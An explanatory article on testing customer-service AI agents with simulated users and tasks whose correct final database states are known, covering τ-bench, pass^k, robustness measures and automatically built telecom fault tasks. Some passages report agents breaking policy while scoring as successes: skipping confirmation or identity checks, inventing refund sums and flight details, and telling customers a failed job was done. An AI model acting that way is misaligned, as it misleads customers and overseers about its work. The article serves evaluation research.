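# Testing AI agents against varied users with synthetic tasks whose correct outcomes are known

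## Agents, simulated users and tasks with a known answer

An AI agent is a language model that talks with a person and calls software tools to do things for them, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or booking a seat. Companies use these agents in customer service, where customers may be vague, impatient or undecided. This makes the agents hard to test, because their success depends partly on what the customer says. An agent that succeeds with a clear, friendly customer may fail with one who wants the same thing but explains it badly.

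Testers can avoid this difficulty by replacing the human customer with a second language model, the simulated user, which follows private instructions. They know beforehand what the company's database should contain when the conversation ends, so a program can compare the expected database with the actual one, and nobody has to read the conversation.

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop has two pending orders, one for a desk lamp and one for a tea kettle. She wants to cancel the lamp and, because she is about to move, have the kettle sent to her new address. The agent has to establish who she is, find both orders, check that neither has shipped, cancel the lamp and redirect the kettle. The rules in this example come from the retail half of τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Sierra, a company selling customer-service agents, released in June 2024. Much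 of the later work on simulated users builds on τ-bench.

### The parts of a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) builds each task from separate pieces. The underlying piece is a database, which for the retail shop holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. Only the kettle customer's profile and her two orders matter to her task.

The agent accesses the database through tools, which are short Python functions. Seven of the 15 retail tools change the data. For the kettle customer, the agent needs one tool to cancel a pending order and another to change the delivery address of a pending order. A third tool changes the default address in a customer's profile, and an agent could call it by mistake.

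The agent receives a policy document that describes how the shop works. The agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and ZIP code, even if the customer provides a user ID. It may cancel an order only if the order is pending and the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". Before any change to the data, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The tools enforce some of these rules by returning an error when the agent breaks them, but others appear only in the policy document.

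The simulated user gets a paragraph of private instructions. For the kettle customer, it would include her name and ZIP code, her reason for cancelling, her full new address, and her wish to leave her profile unchanged until she has moved. It would also specify that she is brief and wants to know how much money she will get back. The instruction about the profile matters because, without it, one run might end with the profile updated and another with the old address still there, and both would be reasonable service.

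Yao and colleagues refined each instruction by trial and error until it allowed only one possible final database. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed any ambiguity they found and ran it again. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and reviewed the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved. People wrote all 165 tasks by hand (115 retail, 50 airline), while code written mostly by a language model generated the database. Later benchmarks also generate the tasks. *τ²-Bench*, for example, uses a program to assemble tasks from small parts.

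The last piece is the gold trace, the stored sequence of tool calls that solves the task. For the kettle customer, the first call cancels the lamp order with the reason "no longer needed", and the second sets the kettle order's address to the new one. Replaying these calls on the starting database produces the ground-truth label, the state that a program scores the run against. The label can also include facts that the agent has to tell the customer, here the refund amount.

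| Part of the task | Agent | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Database | sees only what its tools return | does not see it |
| Tools, calls and results | sees them | does not see them |
| Policy document | sees it | does not see it |
| Private instructions | does not see them | sees them |
| Conversation | sees it | sees it |
| Gold trace and label | does not see them | does not see them |

Formally, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Its state combines the state of the database with the state of the user. The tools are deterministic: the same call on the same data always gives the same result, so a gold trace yields only one final database. The simulated user is random because the language model samples each message afresh, so the conversation varies between runs of the same task while the correct answer stays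 the same.

### One run, from first message to score

The simulated user first asks to cancel an order. The agent asks for an email address, gets a name and ZIP code instead, and uses them to look up the customer's ID. It fetches the customer's profile, finds two order numbers, and reads both orders, which are pending. It asks which order the user means and why they want to cancel, tells them what the refund will be, and waits for a yes before calling the cancellation tool. The user mentions the move only after this. The agent reads the new address back, gets another yes, and changes the kettle order. The user thanks the agent and sends a stop marker, which ends the run.

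Yao and colleagues define the reward as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The action factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the label. The output factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, which a program checks by searching for the exact strings. There is no partial credit, so an agent that cancels the lamp correctly but gets one digit of the new address wrong scores 0.

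The agent's steps don't affect its score, so it could have dealt with the kettle first or looked up other products along the way. Checking the final state is useful because good conversations vary too much for a script to list them all. The drawback, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent that cancels the lamp without waiting for the customer's yes has broken the policy and can still score 1.

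In a real run from τ-bench, also about addresses, the agent failed the task even though the simulated user left satisfied. The user, Mei Patel, had just opened an account and suspected that she had mistyped her address. Her private instructions were to check it and have it corrected in her profile and on all her orders, and then to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read both of her orders, which had the house number 443 instead of 445. It corrected her profile and the order with the jigsaw, then exchanged the puzzle, but it left the wrong address on her other order, and the run scored 0.

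Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's failure because the task required it to check all the orders for wrong addresses, and it corrected only the jigsaw order, which the user had pointed to. That seems fair, but it can be disputed because the simulated user asked for a correction to "the order address", in the singular, and never said it wanted every order checked. A score of 0 doesn't show how much the user's request contributed to the failure.

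In 2024 the best agent tested, which used GPT-4o, solved 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Sierra released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, with corrected versions of the older tasks, text agents that reason before they answer reached about 85%. On a new banking domain, where the agent must find the rules in 698 documents, the best model solved about 25% of the tasks. A program still checks success there by the changes to the database.

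### Reliable, robust and merely able

An average success rate conceals something that a shop would want to know, namely whether the agent that helped one customer today will help the next one with the same problem. For this Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability 0.8 in each run, then

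pass^3 = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, three customers in a row will all get what they came for only about half the time. The older, similarly named measure pass@k gives the chance of at least one success in k runs, which here is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.99. It suits programming problems, where one can generate many attempts and keep whichever works, but a customer whose order the agent has wrongly cancelled isn't helped by success in other attempts.

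In practice the true success rate, 0.8 in the example above, is unknown. The tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Cubing 8/10 would give 0.51, but estimates made that way are too high on average.

The overall average isn't enough to calculate pass^k, which also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. The GPT-4o agent's average success rate on retail tasks was 61%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured figure was just under 25%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

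An agent is robust to user behaviour if its success rate falls little when customers behave differently but the task stays the same. The robustness drop is the size of that fall. Suppose one agent solves 90% of a set of tasks with patient customers and 72% with impatient ones, while a weaker agent solves 50% and 48%. The drops are 18 points and 2 points. The weaker agent is far more robust, but the shop should still choose the stronger one because it does better with both kinds of customer. A robustness figure can therefore be misleading without the success rates. The comparison also assumes that the correct outcome is the same for both kinds of customer, and that the agent can still reach it when the customer is impatient.

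Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same distinctions, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, which treat capability and dependability as separate. They define robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, which gives 0.80 and 0.96 for the two agents above. Their disturbances are tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions, so adding an impatient customer extends their scheme. They place pass^k under consistency, but their own measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 on this measure but 0 on pass^k, because pass^k mixes consistency with ability. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

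The field uses "robustness" loosely, and often not in the sense needed here. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench family to Southeast Asian languages, defines it as pass^k divided by the average success rate, which gives 0.64 in the example with a success rate of 0.8 and three runs. This ratio measures repeatability. It also reflects a little of the user's influence, since the simulated customer's wording changes between runs, but the customer and the instructions stay the same. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) is closer to the sense needed here because it varies the customer's emotion and how the customer expresses it while keeping the task and environment fixed. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) is also closer, and reports that agents did significantly worse when the simulated users became impatient, wandered off the subject or left their sentences unfinished.

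### Before language models

Simulated customers and the idea of judging a conversation by its result both predate language models. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems that separated what the task required from how the system behaved in conversation. Early simulators also varied how cooperative the customer was. According to *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (2021), one simulated callers who were very cooperative, cooperative or not very cooperative.

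*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the design that became most popular. It gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal might be to find a bar in the town centre that serves beer and get its name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top and "goodbye" at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the simulator adds a correction to the top of the stack and says it next. People often call this a rule-based simulator, but according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) that is wrong, because probabilities govern its choices, even if the designers set them by hand.

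Such a user keeps to its goal, but it communicates in coded moves such as "inform: drinks = beer". *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) describes a simulator in which an agenda picks the move and a neural network puts it into words. A large language model needs only a paragraph of instructions, without an agenda or codes, and it can produce any sentence a customer might, but it is harder to control. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, list among its weaknesses that it invents behaviour and is hard to restrict to human mental limits, such as a poor memory.

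Researchers still hire people to test agents, but people produce far fewer dialogues than a simulator can. Schatzmann and colleagues trained their system on 60,000 simulated dialogues and then tested it with 40 people, who produced 160. The system found a suitable venue in 145 of these, so the simulator had been good enough to learn from. Recruiting testers takes time and money, as *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes, and a new version of the agent means recruiting again. People are also hard to reuse, because someone who has already done a task with one agent knows where the difficulties are and won't be confused in the same way with the next. A simulated user starts every run with no memory of the last. A conversation in τ-bench cost 61 cents at 2024 prices, 38 for the agent and 23 for the simulated user.

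A program can score generated tasks exactly and at little cost, and the tester can run as many as the budget allows. But the tasks may differ from those real customers bring, and the simulated users may not behave as real customers do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) both examine the second problem by comparing simulated customers with real people on τ-bench.

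## Why a known answer lets one task test many kinds of user

The kettle customer wants one order cancelled and the other sent to her new address. Whether she is curt, rambles, or answers every question with half a sentence, the shop's database should end up the same. The correct outcome depends on the user's goal, the starting database and the policy, not on the user's manner. A tester can therefore create a label-preserving variation by changing only the user's manner, and score the new conversation against the original label.

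The user's manner can still change the conversation, and therefore the final state of the database. The test checks whether that final state still matches the label.

The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. A tester who doesn't know a program's correct output may still know how a change in the input should affect it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this to language software. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a typo, while its directional tests use changes that should shift the answer in a known way. Neither kind needs a stored correct answer, but without one, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. Comparing each answer with a stored correct one catches this error.

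Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, applied the idea to agents by comparing end states instead of text. Two wordings of a request form a pair if both should leave the system in an equivalent state, whatever steps the agent takes. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reordered constraints and added irrelevant remarks and mid-course corrections. That result comes from 20 tasks, and Gupta varied only the text of the request, not how a user behaves during a conversation.

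### When the label holds and when it fails

The argument holds only if the user's goal and facts stay fixed, the agent can still obtain everything it needs, and the user stays until the work is done. It also fails if the policy refers to the user's manner, for instance by requiring agents to transfer abusive customers to a human.

Suppose the kettle customer is impatient, opens with "cancel the lamp" and complains at every question. If she still supplies her details and an explicit yes to each change, however rudely, the label is still correct. If she refuses to confirm the address, an agent that follows the policy cannot change it, so scoring it 0 would penalise correct behaviour. The tester has to decide beforehand whether "Stop asking and do it" counts as a yes.

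*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* describes safeguards against this. The simulator splits the user's goal into pieces of information, and a language model tracks which pieces the user has passed on. If a message is cut off, the tracker marks the lost piece as unsent, so the simulated user brings it up again. Another model stops the user from ending the conversation while the agent still has something to do or confirm. The researchers also reran any conversation in which part of the goal never came up. They could then use one database label to score a task whether the user was impatient, rambled or sent incomplete messages.

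These safeguards narrow what the test measures. A real impatient customer may never volunteer the missing fact, but the simulator makes sure the simulated customer does. The drop in robustness therefore reflects how the user talks and excludes failures that withheld information would cause.

Now suppose that she decides to keep the lamp when the agent asks her to confirm the cancellation. An agent that did as she asked would fail under the old label, so the task needs a new one, which the tester can get by deleting the cancellation from the gold trace and replaying the rest. If she changes her mind after the agent has cancelled the order, no retail tool can restore it, so a fast agent and a slow one would need different labels. The tester can avoid this by tying the change of mind to a fixed event, such as the agent's request for confirmation. If she only gives her old ZIP code and corrects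 it in the next message, her goal is the same and the label still applies.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 tasks in which the user changes goals. Each task lists its goals in advance, such as logging in, reviewing transactions and then disputing one, and the simulated user works through them in order. Because the goal changes, the benchmark replaces a single pass or fail with a weighted average of scores for the agent's actions, its behaviour and the information it gives. It also counts a change of goal as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the user to a person. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of the changes but averaged only 60% on the task score, so it was much better at noticing a new goal than at meeting it.

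The customer may also leave, and if she closes the chat before giving her new address, no agent can reach the labelled state. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, demanding simulated users left early in 27–32% of sessions, compared with 12–19% for more tolerant ones. Discarding these runs could hide a failure by the agent, which may have driven the user away. In the sessions that ended early, agents scored 0.23 for keeping track of what the user had said, compared with 0.98 in the others, while their score for asking clarifying questions fell only from 1.43 to 1.25. Poor tracking may have caused users to leave, but a short session also gives an agent less chance to show that it was keeping track.

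The safest course is to report the success rate both over all runs and among users who stayed. If 30 of 100 impatient users leave and the agent succeeds with 56 of the other 70, these rates are 56% and 80%. The first is closer to what the shop experiences, and the second covers only conversations in which the label was reachable.

### What each kind of check can detect

A label can be more than a copy of the final database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of check, and each task can use any subset of them. The table also includes a sixth kind, rules about required or forbidden actions.

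| Check | For the kettle customer | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The whole database equals the label | A missing yes, false statements, a needlessly long conversation |
| Assertions about the state | The kettle order has the new address | Unwanted changes that no assertion covers |
| Assertions about the conversation, judged by a language model | The agent explained the refund before cancelling | Anything that the judging model misreads |
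| Matching of actions | Both gold calls appear in the run | Harmful extra calls |
| Information told to the user | The refund amount appears in the agent's messages | False statements around the correct figure |
| Required or forbidden actions | The agent identifies her before changing anything | Breaches that no rule covers |

Comparing the whole database is stricter than asserting a few facts about it. If the agent also changed the address in the customer's profile, which she didn't want, the comparison would fail the run, while the assertion about the kettle order would pass it. But the comparison can be too strict. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports cases where an assertion about the conversation correctly accepted an alternative solution, but the database comparison rejected it simply because the data had changed.

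Checks on the agent's path are wrong more often. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a rule that required tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 runs with a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the ordinary checker passed. This is a particular problem when users vary, because a customer who gives her facts out of order forces the agent to take different steps. A check that penalised those steps would record a drop in robustness even though the service was fine. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated users vaguer and less cooperative, keeps the gold tool calls unchanged, and scores only the final state. But it also adds misleading records to the database, so the reported falls in success combine the effects of a harder user and a harder starting state.

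Ignoring the path also lets faults go unnoticed, and the missing yes is only one example. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, and had GPT-5 judge whether each successful run also followed the policy, reported rules and data truthfully, did what it claimed, respected the user's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral scored 68% and Kimi 61% on the benchmark's own measure, but when only clean successes counted, Mistral scored 16% and Kimi 27%. Mistral's faults included wrong refund sums and invented flight details, which a customer might act on.

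People who reviewed 131 of these flawed airline successes agreed with the judge in about 94% of cases. They didn't search for breaches that the judge had overlooked, so the true share could be higher. The count also gives every breach equal weight, although some are much more serious than others. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs. But most of the breaches they recorded for that model were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which no customer would notice. Another model, o4-mini, skipped the identity check seven times, which could expose someone's account.

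In a robustness test, an agent may break rules more often as users become more difficult. If it stops asking for confirmation once a customer gets angry, its score on final states would not drop. Checking every kind of user's conversations against a few rules about required and forbidden actions would reveal this with little effort. Some rules can be simple pairs of calls, and Sharma and colleagues' tool extracts forbidden pairs from the agent's instructions.

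### Measuring the drop on the same tasks

Because a task's correct outcome stays the same when the user's manner changes, the same task can be used to compare different users. For task i, let xᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds with the cooperative user and 0 if it fails, and define yᵢ the same way for the impatient user. The robustness drop is the average of xᵢ − yᵢ over all tasks. This paired difference is more precise than a comparison between two separate sets of tasks, because it isn't affected by differences in difficulty between sets.

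How much more precise depends on how often the two outcomes disagree. Suppose the success rate falls from 70% to 65%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of tasks required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 0.05²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for those two percentages. With separate sets of tasks, the variance is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4375, and n is about 1,370 tasks for each kind of user. With the same tasks for both, suppose that 10% fail only with the impatient user and 5% fail only with the cooperative one. The variance is then 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and n is about 460 tasks in all.

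Tasks that the agent solves with both users, or with neither, don't contribute to the difference in its results between them. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired outcomes, therefore uses only the disagreements, which are the tasks that the agent solves with one user but not the other, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. Here there would be 46 disagreements in one direction and 23 in the other.

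Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by less when the two users often produce different outcomes on the same task. If 20% of tasks fail only with the impatient user and 15% fail only with the cooperative one, the drop is still 5 points, but detecting it takes about 1,090 tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the source of the paired formula, reports that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between language models. The factor of three in the example is therefore plausible but somewhat optimistic, although Kotawala compared different models on the same questions rather than one agent with different users.

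Many benchmarks are far smaller than this. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks. If an agent runs each task once and succeeds on 70% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. Pairing the results by task helps, but if 5% of tasks still fail only with the cooperative user, 50 tasks are enough to reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more.

A benchmark loses this advantage if it runs each task with only one kind of user. The telecom part of *τ²-Bench* randomly assigns each of its 114 tasks an easy user, a hard user, or a user without a description. Comparing easy and hard users therefore means comparing different tasks, with roughly 38 in each group and a margin of error of about 21 points. Running every task with every kind of user would fix this without any new labels.

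Repeating runs is no substitute for adding tasks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) covers 4,320 runs but only 30 tasks, and rightly computes its margins of error from the 30. Generated tasks have a related problem. An agent tends to pass or fail tasks from the same template together, so 500 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent tasks. Kotawala saw this effect on a leaderboard of ten models. When every question was treated as independent, the test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs of models. Treating questions on the same subject as related raised that number to six.

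### 9,000 scores from 500 labels

Suppose a tester has 500 tasks and runs each one three times with each of six kinds of user. That makes 500 × 6 × 3 = 9,000 runs, all scored from 500 labels. If each task needed a separate label for each kind of user, the tester would have to produce 3,000.

Comparing the cooperative baseline with each of the other five kinds of user takes five tests, which would raise false alarms too often at the 5% level. Using the 1% level for each test raises the number of tasks needed in the earlier example from 460 to about 690, more than the tester has. Averaging three runs of each task lowers that number by cutting one part of the variance, the chance differences between runs, to a third. If that part made up two thirds of the total variance, about 380 tasks would be enough. Further repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation between tasks.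 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that includes the number of repeats.

Human graders would be too slow to check every run. In *Counsel* (2026), Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues report that trained annotators needed about 20 minutes for each τ-bench run, even though they reviewed only the steps a language model had already flagged as errors. At that speed, 9,000 runs would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. Graders who only had to mark success or failure might be quicker, but they would not necessarily be consistent. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone-operating agent had succeeded. People can still assess things that a database comparison cannot, such as whether the customer felt well treated, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in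 User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* collects such ratings from people who play the customer.

A language model judge is much cheaper. Sharma and colleagues' tool costs about $0.019 per run, or roughly $170 for all 9,000. Each run takes about 139 seconds, but the tool can process runs in parallel. Producing the conversations would cost far more, about $5,500 at τ-bench's 2024 price of 61 cents each. But a language model judge can be less accurate than a program that reads the final state. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, such a program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and a language model judge agreed on 95.

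The judge's errors also follow a pattern. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs from *τ²-Bench*, of which 1,730 had failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent told the user that the job was done. Advani asked five language models, released in 2024 and 2025, to tell these false successes from real ones. Confident closing messages misled the models, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

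This makes such judges especially risky for comparing kinds of user. An impatient customer changes how a conversation ends, and perhaps how confident the agent's last message sounds. If the judge's errors differ between impatient and patient customers, they could produce a false drop in measured robustness or hide a real one. A final-state check applies the same comparison to both kinds of customer.

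Reusing labels also multiplies mistakes, since one faulty label affects 18 scores. If the fault makes the task impossible, the agent fails with every kind of user and the paired difference is always zero. If 10% of the tasks had this fault, a true drop of 10 points on the sound tasks would appear as a drop of 9 points.

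## Building tasks from small faults with known repairs

A wrong label makes every score that depends on it unreliable, so anyone who generates tasks in bulk needs a way to check the labels without reading each one. The telecom part of *τ²-Bench* starts with a working phone. A program breaks the phone in a few known ways and stores the repair for each. It can then check the labels by replaying the repairs and testing whether the phone works again.

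The agent in these tasks does technical support for a mobile network. It can read and change the company's records, which hold four customers, nine phone lines and five plans, but only the customer can operate the phone. For example, the agent can switch on roaming for the customer's line, but the customer has to turn off airplane mode.

### Composing one task from two faults

Barres and colleagues define each fault by three sets of functions. The first set creates the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on. The second repairs it, using only tools that the agent or the customer has. The third contains assertions that test whether the repair worked, for example by checking that the phone has a connection.

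Faults that exclude one another go into the same group, and a task takes at most one fault from each group. The mock phone lists its SIM card as active, missing or locked, so "missing" and "locked" can't both appear in one task. If the groups contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on faults, the number of possible combinations is

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × (n₃ + 1) × … − 1.

The 1 added in each bracket stands for leaving that group out, and the final subtraction removes the case with no faults. Four faults split into groups of two, one and one give 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 tasks.

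Suppose a customer is abroad and has no mobile data. The program has combined two faults: her phone is in airplane mode, and the company has disabled roaming for her line. The phone's own roaming setting is already on. The assertion is that a speed test on the phone gives an excellent result.

| Step | Airplane mode | Roaming on her line | Assertion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working phone | off | enabled | yes |
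| The program creates both faults | on | disabled | no |
| First repair: the customer turns off airplane mode | off | disabled | no |
| Second repair: the agent enables roaming | off | enabled | yes |

The program makes two automatic checks. Write s for the state with both faults, R₁ and R₂ for the repairs, and A for the assertions, with 1 meaning that they all hold. The task is valid if

A(R₂(R₁(s))) = 1 and A(R₁(s)) = A(s) = 0.

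The first condition, that the stored repairs solve the task, catches faults that interfere with one another. For example, the phone's airplane-mode tool toggles the setting, so if two faults in one task were both repaired by calling it, the second call would undo the first and the assertion would fail.

The second condition, set by Barres and colleagues, is that the task must stay unsolved until all the repairs are in place. Replaying the repairs in a single order proves only that the last one is necessary, so an earlier one could be superfluous. For instance, picture messages need mobile data but not fast data, so a fault that only slows the connection would add nothing to a picture-message task. A tester can rule this out by replaying the repairs several times, leaving out a different one each time. This check matters because the number of faults is used to measure difficulty.

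*Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's open code, describes a further safeguard. The program starts a fresh copy of the simulated world, confirms that the phone works before any fault is added, and then replays everything there.

Some faults have no repair. If the customer has locked her SIM card by entering the wrong PIN, the agent can't unlock it and should transfer her to a human. Barres and colleagues write that assertions alone decide success in telecom, but according to the guide, the code also requires the transfer in these 32 cases. Replaying repairs can't confirm that a transfer is the correct outcome, so that label rests on the policy document, which requires the agent to transfer customers with locked SIM cards.

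### From 15 groups to 114 tasks

The library has 15 groups of faults and covers three reasons for calling: no service, faulty mobile data, and picture messages that won't send. The generator produced 2,285 tasks from it. Barres and colleagues sampled 114 of these for the benchmark, balancing them across the three reasons and the number of faults. The sampled tasks have between two and nine faults each, and 72 have four or fewer.

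In the 2025 tests, agents did worse as the number of faults rose. When a task needed more than seven actions, success with a simulated user was close to zero. The number of faults is a convenient measure of difficulty because the tester can set it in advance, but it also varies with the type of problem. All ten tasks with eight or nine faults concern picture messages, while no task about lost service has more than five. Picture messages depend on mobile data, which depends on service, so these tasks also require a longer chain of diagnosis. Comparing tasks with the same reason for calling would better separate the effect of more faults from that of a longer diagnosis, though there are only 29 to 49 tasks for each reason.

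### A simulated user with a phone

In the retail tasks, the simulated user gets all its information from its private instructions. In the telecom tasks, it also has 15 tools for reading the state of a mock phone and 15 for changing it. The phone is a small program with settings such as signal strength, SIM status and data saver. Changes the agent makes in the company's records also affect the phone. For example, enabling roaming for the line lets the phone connect abroad.

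The simulated user's instructions describe only the symptom. In one published task, the user is John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. He doesn't know that the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is badly seated. When the agent asks him to look, he calls a tool and reports the result. He may use a tool only at the agent's request and must refuse to do several things at once. These limits keep him from diagnosing the phone alone, in which case the task wouldn't test the agent.

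This arrangement suits tests with varied users because the hidden facts are in the phone, so a tester can rewrite the customer's personality without accidentally changing or revealing them. Reviewers also found that the simulated user made fewer errors in the telecom tasks than in the retail and airline tasks. Sierra makes the stronger claim that the simulator won't invent device settings.

The simulated user can report accurately because the phone has a real state to check, but the language model playing the user can still ignore that state. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a run in which the simulated user, Google's Gemma 26B, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone didn't change. In another run, it reported that a picture had been sent, although the last check had failed. The score is better protected than the conversation because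 the assertions check the phone itself rather than the user's account of it. However, an agent that relies on a false report may still fail through no fault of its own.

Each task also has an easy persona, a hard persona, or none. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and gives detailed feedback on each instruction. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, shares information only when asked, and may worry that restarting the phone will delete precious photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but with no persona they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

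This comparison is weak because each persona comes with different tasks, and the way the program assigns personas could weaken it further. The paper describes the assignment as random, but according to the unofficial guide, the code rotates through the three personas. If the tasks come in a regular order, rotation could pair certain faults with one persona more often than with the others.

### Working alone and guiding a user

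To find out how much of the difficulty comes from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without one. The agent received a written ticket with the problem and the condition for success, and it controlled the phone's tools as well as its own. They also revised the policy document, replacing instructions to ask the user to do something with instructions for the agent to do it itself.

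OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks when it worked alone but 34% when it had to guide a customer, a drop of 18 points. The success rate of o4-mini fell 25 points, from about 67% to 42%.

Known repairs make this comparison possible. A repair is a tool call that changes the phone in the same way whoever makes it, so the same faults, repairs and assertions serve both conditions without a second answer key. The stored repairs also allow a third condition, in which the agent receives the full list of calls and only has to guide the customer through them. Both models did better with the list, and o4-mini gained more, so finding the faults was a substantial part of the difficulty too. A more detailed troubleshooting guide helped slightly in the first two conditions but hurt in the third. Barres and colleagues suspect that it confused an agent that already had the answer.

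John Smith's task shows how a customer makes the work harder. In the run without him, the agent checked the network status and saw in one result that airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid. In the run with him, Smith called the same tool and got the same result, but told the agent only what it had asked about, which was airplane mode and the missing signal. The agent had him turn off airplane mode, heard that there was still no signal, and only then asked about the SIM card. It solved the task both times, but with Smith it had to ask about the SIM card to learn of a fault that the phone had already displayed.

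The loss of about 20 points therefore has several causes. The agent must give clear instructions, but it also sees less, takes more turns and lacks the ticket's plain statement of the goal. The simulated user also causes some of the failures, since reviewers found that it made mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations. The loss measures the effect of having a customer rather than none, whereas a robustness drop in the sense used so far compares one kind of customer with another.

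For current models, the drop in score from working with a user has nearly disappeared on these tasks. GPT-5 scores 93.9% on telecom in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, close to its 95.8% on the official leaderboard. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing firm, the best models reach 99.1%, failing about one task in 114, so they could gain at most one point by working alone. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test in its overall index with the banking test from *τ³-Bench*, which it described as harder, more realistic and better at separating the strongest models.

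The choice of simulated user still makes a difference. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven language models as the customer. The agent's telecom score ranged from 83.3% (95 tasks solved) with Gemma 26B to 96.5% (110 tasks) with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each task only once per simulated user, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 15 tasks. When the best agents score within a percentage point of each other, their order on a leaderboard that allowed different simulated users would depend mostly on which user each agent was tested with.

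### How much the checks prove

There is some indirect evidence that the automatic checks work. *τ²-Bench* inherited its retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, where people wrote them by hand. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models that uses the benchmark, notes that the latest release contains more than 75 fixes to those tasks, while the telecom tasks are unchanged. We would expect this difference if the checks had caught errors in the telecom tasks early, although people may also have examined the older tasks more closely.

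The generated tasks are provably correct, as Barres and colleagues say, but only within the simulated world. According to the policy document, a customer who resets the network settings must restart the phone before the change takes effect. If a programmer forgot this rule and made the mock phone apply the change at once, a stored repair without the restart would pass both checks. An agent that never mentioned restarting would also pass, but a real customer who followed its advice would still have no connection.

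The assertions must also cover everything the customer wants. In another published task, John Smith is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but doesn't want to change plans. If his allowance has run out, buying data or changing plans would restore his connection. A speed test would pass either way, so the label needs another assertion about the plan or the purchase.

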